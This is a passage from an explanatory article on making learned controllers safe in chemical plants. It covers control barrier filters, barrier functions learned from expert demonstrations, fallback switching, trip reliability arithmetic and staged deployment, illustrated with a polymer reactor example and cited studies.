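The filter passes any action that satisfies this condition. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that does.

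Suppose *h* is 360 minus the reactor's temperature in kelvin and κ is 0.2. At 352 K, *h* is 8 and may fall to 6.4, so the next temperature can be at most 353.6 K. Suppose also that each extra 0.1 kg/h of initiator raises the next reading by 1 K. If the controller proposes adding 0.3 kg/h, the filter cuts this to 0.16 kg/h. At 358 K it would allow only 0.04 kg/h. The filter becomes stricter as the temperature nears 360 K, whereas Durkin and colleagues' correction layer steers towards the setpoint.

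The calculation uses no accident data, but it relies on a plant model to predict the next temperature. If the true effect at 358 K is 3 K per 0.1 kg/h instead of 1 K, the filter allows three times the rise it should.

The filter may also have no action that keeps the reactor below 360 K, for example at 359 K with the coolant already at its coldest and plenty of unreacted initiator in the tank. A valid barrier function has to exclude such states in advance, so the engineer has to know how the reactor behaves near its limits, even if the plant has never had an accident there.

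### Learning a filter from safe data

Researchers have tried to learn barrier functions from examples of safe operation instead of writing them by hand. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) starts with an expert's safe runs and a reference controller that does the same task but may be unsafe. Inverse constraint learning looks for a rule that would explain why the expert avoids some states that the reference controller enters. The method uses this rule to label newly simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains the barrier function on those labels.

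On the polymer reactor, a controller optimized only for speed might pass through 365 K, while skilled operators never do. From this difference, the method could infer that 365 K is dangerous. Neither the controller nor the operators would run the reactor at 335 K, which is slow but safe, so the absence of data there wouldn't by itself suggest a hazard. The method could therefore mislabel fewer safe states than a rule that treats every unrecorded state as unsafe.

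However, the method also requires a model of the system's dynamics, so its unsafe examples are only as accurate as that model. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) describes another attempt to build neural barriers from recorded demonstrations.

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026), a robotics paper, reviews methods that learn from demonstrations without safety labels and finds that they still need recorded actions and an unsafe region specified in advance. Its method removes both requirements by learning the barrier function while a controller practises imitating the expert. An industrial plant would have to provide a simulator for that practice.

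These methods therefore replace accident records with other knowledge of danger, such as a model, a specified unsafe region or practice runs. They also depend on the experts having operated safely. A filter learned from the Texas City startups could have classified the overfilled tower as safe and the level in the written procedure as dangerous.

### Returning to the old controller

Plants can also switch back to the old controller when the measurements look unfamiliar, using one of the distance measures from the audit. The threshold is hard to choose. A detector that flags 1 percent of ordinary half-hours would switch controllers about 175 times a year, and operators might turn the detector off. A less sensitive one might react only when the reactor is already close to tripping.

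The old controller may not cope with the upset either, but its behaviour is known and operators understand it, as long as they use it often enough to stay in practice. If the thermometer gives a wrong reading that looks normal, the switch to the old controller won't happen.

Sudarshan and Seider's predicted probabilities offer another way to decide when to switch. Their system raises a first alarm at a 20 percent chance of reaching the abnormal state and a second at 50 percent. If the predictions are accurate, 40 percent of first alarms should lead to a second, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Engineers can check this in a simulator without waiting for accidents. In a real plant, operators' responses to the alarms would change the result.

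### Does the trip already contain the risk?

An independent trip doesn't learn from the operating record, so missing accidents can't corrupt it. If a learned controller causes no more trips than the old one and leaves the reactor no harder to shut down, the trip protects as well as before. This gives some support to the objection that substitutes for accident data are unnecessary because the trip will shut the reactor down whatever the controller does.

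But more trips mean more chances for a trip to fail, as in the earlier example of censored upsets. Sudarshan and colleagues also point out that shutdowns bring production losses, maintenance and delayed start-ups. The restarts carry their own risk. In this invented calculation, the trip fails one time in 100 and a restart leads to an accident one time in 500:

| Per year | Old controller | Learned controller |
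|---|---|---|
| Times the trip has to act | 0.4 | 2 |
| Runaways because the trip fails (× 0.01) | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Restarts after successful trips | 0.396 | 1.98 |
| Accidents during restarts (× 0.002) | 0.0008 | 0.004 |
| All accidents | 0.0048 | 0.024 |
| Average time between accidents | 208 years | 42 years |

The trip is equally reliable in both columns, but accidents become five times as frequent. To bring runaways back to their old rate, the plant would need a trip that fails only one time in 500, and it would still have the extra restarts.

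The controller can also make the trip less effective. Shutting off the feed at 360 K may stop the reaction when the tank holds the usual amount of initiator. If the learned controller has let twice as much build up, the same trip might come too late. The failure rate of one in 100 would then no longer apply, even though the trip itself is unchanged.

### Staged deployment

A plant can introduce a learned controller gradually and use the data recorded at each stage to improve the next version. In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) tested this idea at Siemens on a simulator that imitates common difficulties in industrial control. In each round, their algorithm learns a model from the existing data, trains ten policies in that model, runs each policy for 200 steps and adds the results to the data.

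The ten policies are made to differ so that the new data cover more situations. Training rewards nine of them for keeping their predicted paths apart. The tenth is trained only for performance and safety, and Najib and colleagues used it to measure progress.

In one experiment, fixed bounds kept three controlled variables between 30 and 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. The initial data had a score of 216.5, where lower is better.

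| Stage | Cost without the reward for variety | Cost with the reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203.5 | 204.3 |
| 2 | 194.0 | 190.6 |
| 3 | 189.2 | 186.5 |
| 4 | 188.9 | 182.7 |

Costs fell by 13 to 16 percent over four stages, so repeating the process clearly helped. The evidence that variety helped is weaker. The final results with and without it differ by 6.2, but the standard error of the result without it is 4.8. The tests also measured costs rather than accidents.

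Fixed bounds work only if the actions affect the bounded variables in a known linear way. An engineer could bound the polymer reactor's coolant setting this way, but not its temperature. In a second experiment, Najib and colleagues instead penalised actions that were unlikely under past behaviour. With the reward for variety, the cost fell from 234.0 to 194.0 in three stages.

That second method restrains the controller less as the data become more varied, and Najib and colleagues expect it to weaken with each stage. On a plant, the controller could move from 352 to 354 K, then treat 354 K as familiar and make another small move to 356 K.

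A plant would probably start more cautiously than the simulation did. The controller could at first only make recommendations, then act with an operator's approval, and later run by itself within narrow limits. The engineer could widen those limits after checking the counts of refusals, blocked actions and trips described earlier. Trips alone are too rare to be a useful guide. By the rule of three, a year without a trip is consistent with a rate as high as three a year, more than seven times the old controller's 0.4.

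Each stage adds data close to the conditions the plant has already operated under. A stage at 354 K may record useful recoveries from 356 K, but it shouldn't record anything at 365 K. The outer limits therefore have to come from the physics and the hazard study, and the engineer shouldn't relax them just because the previous stage went well.
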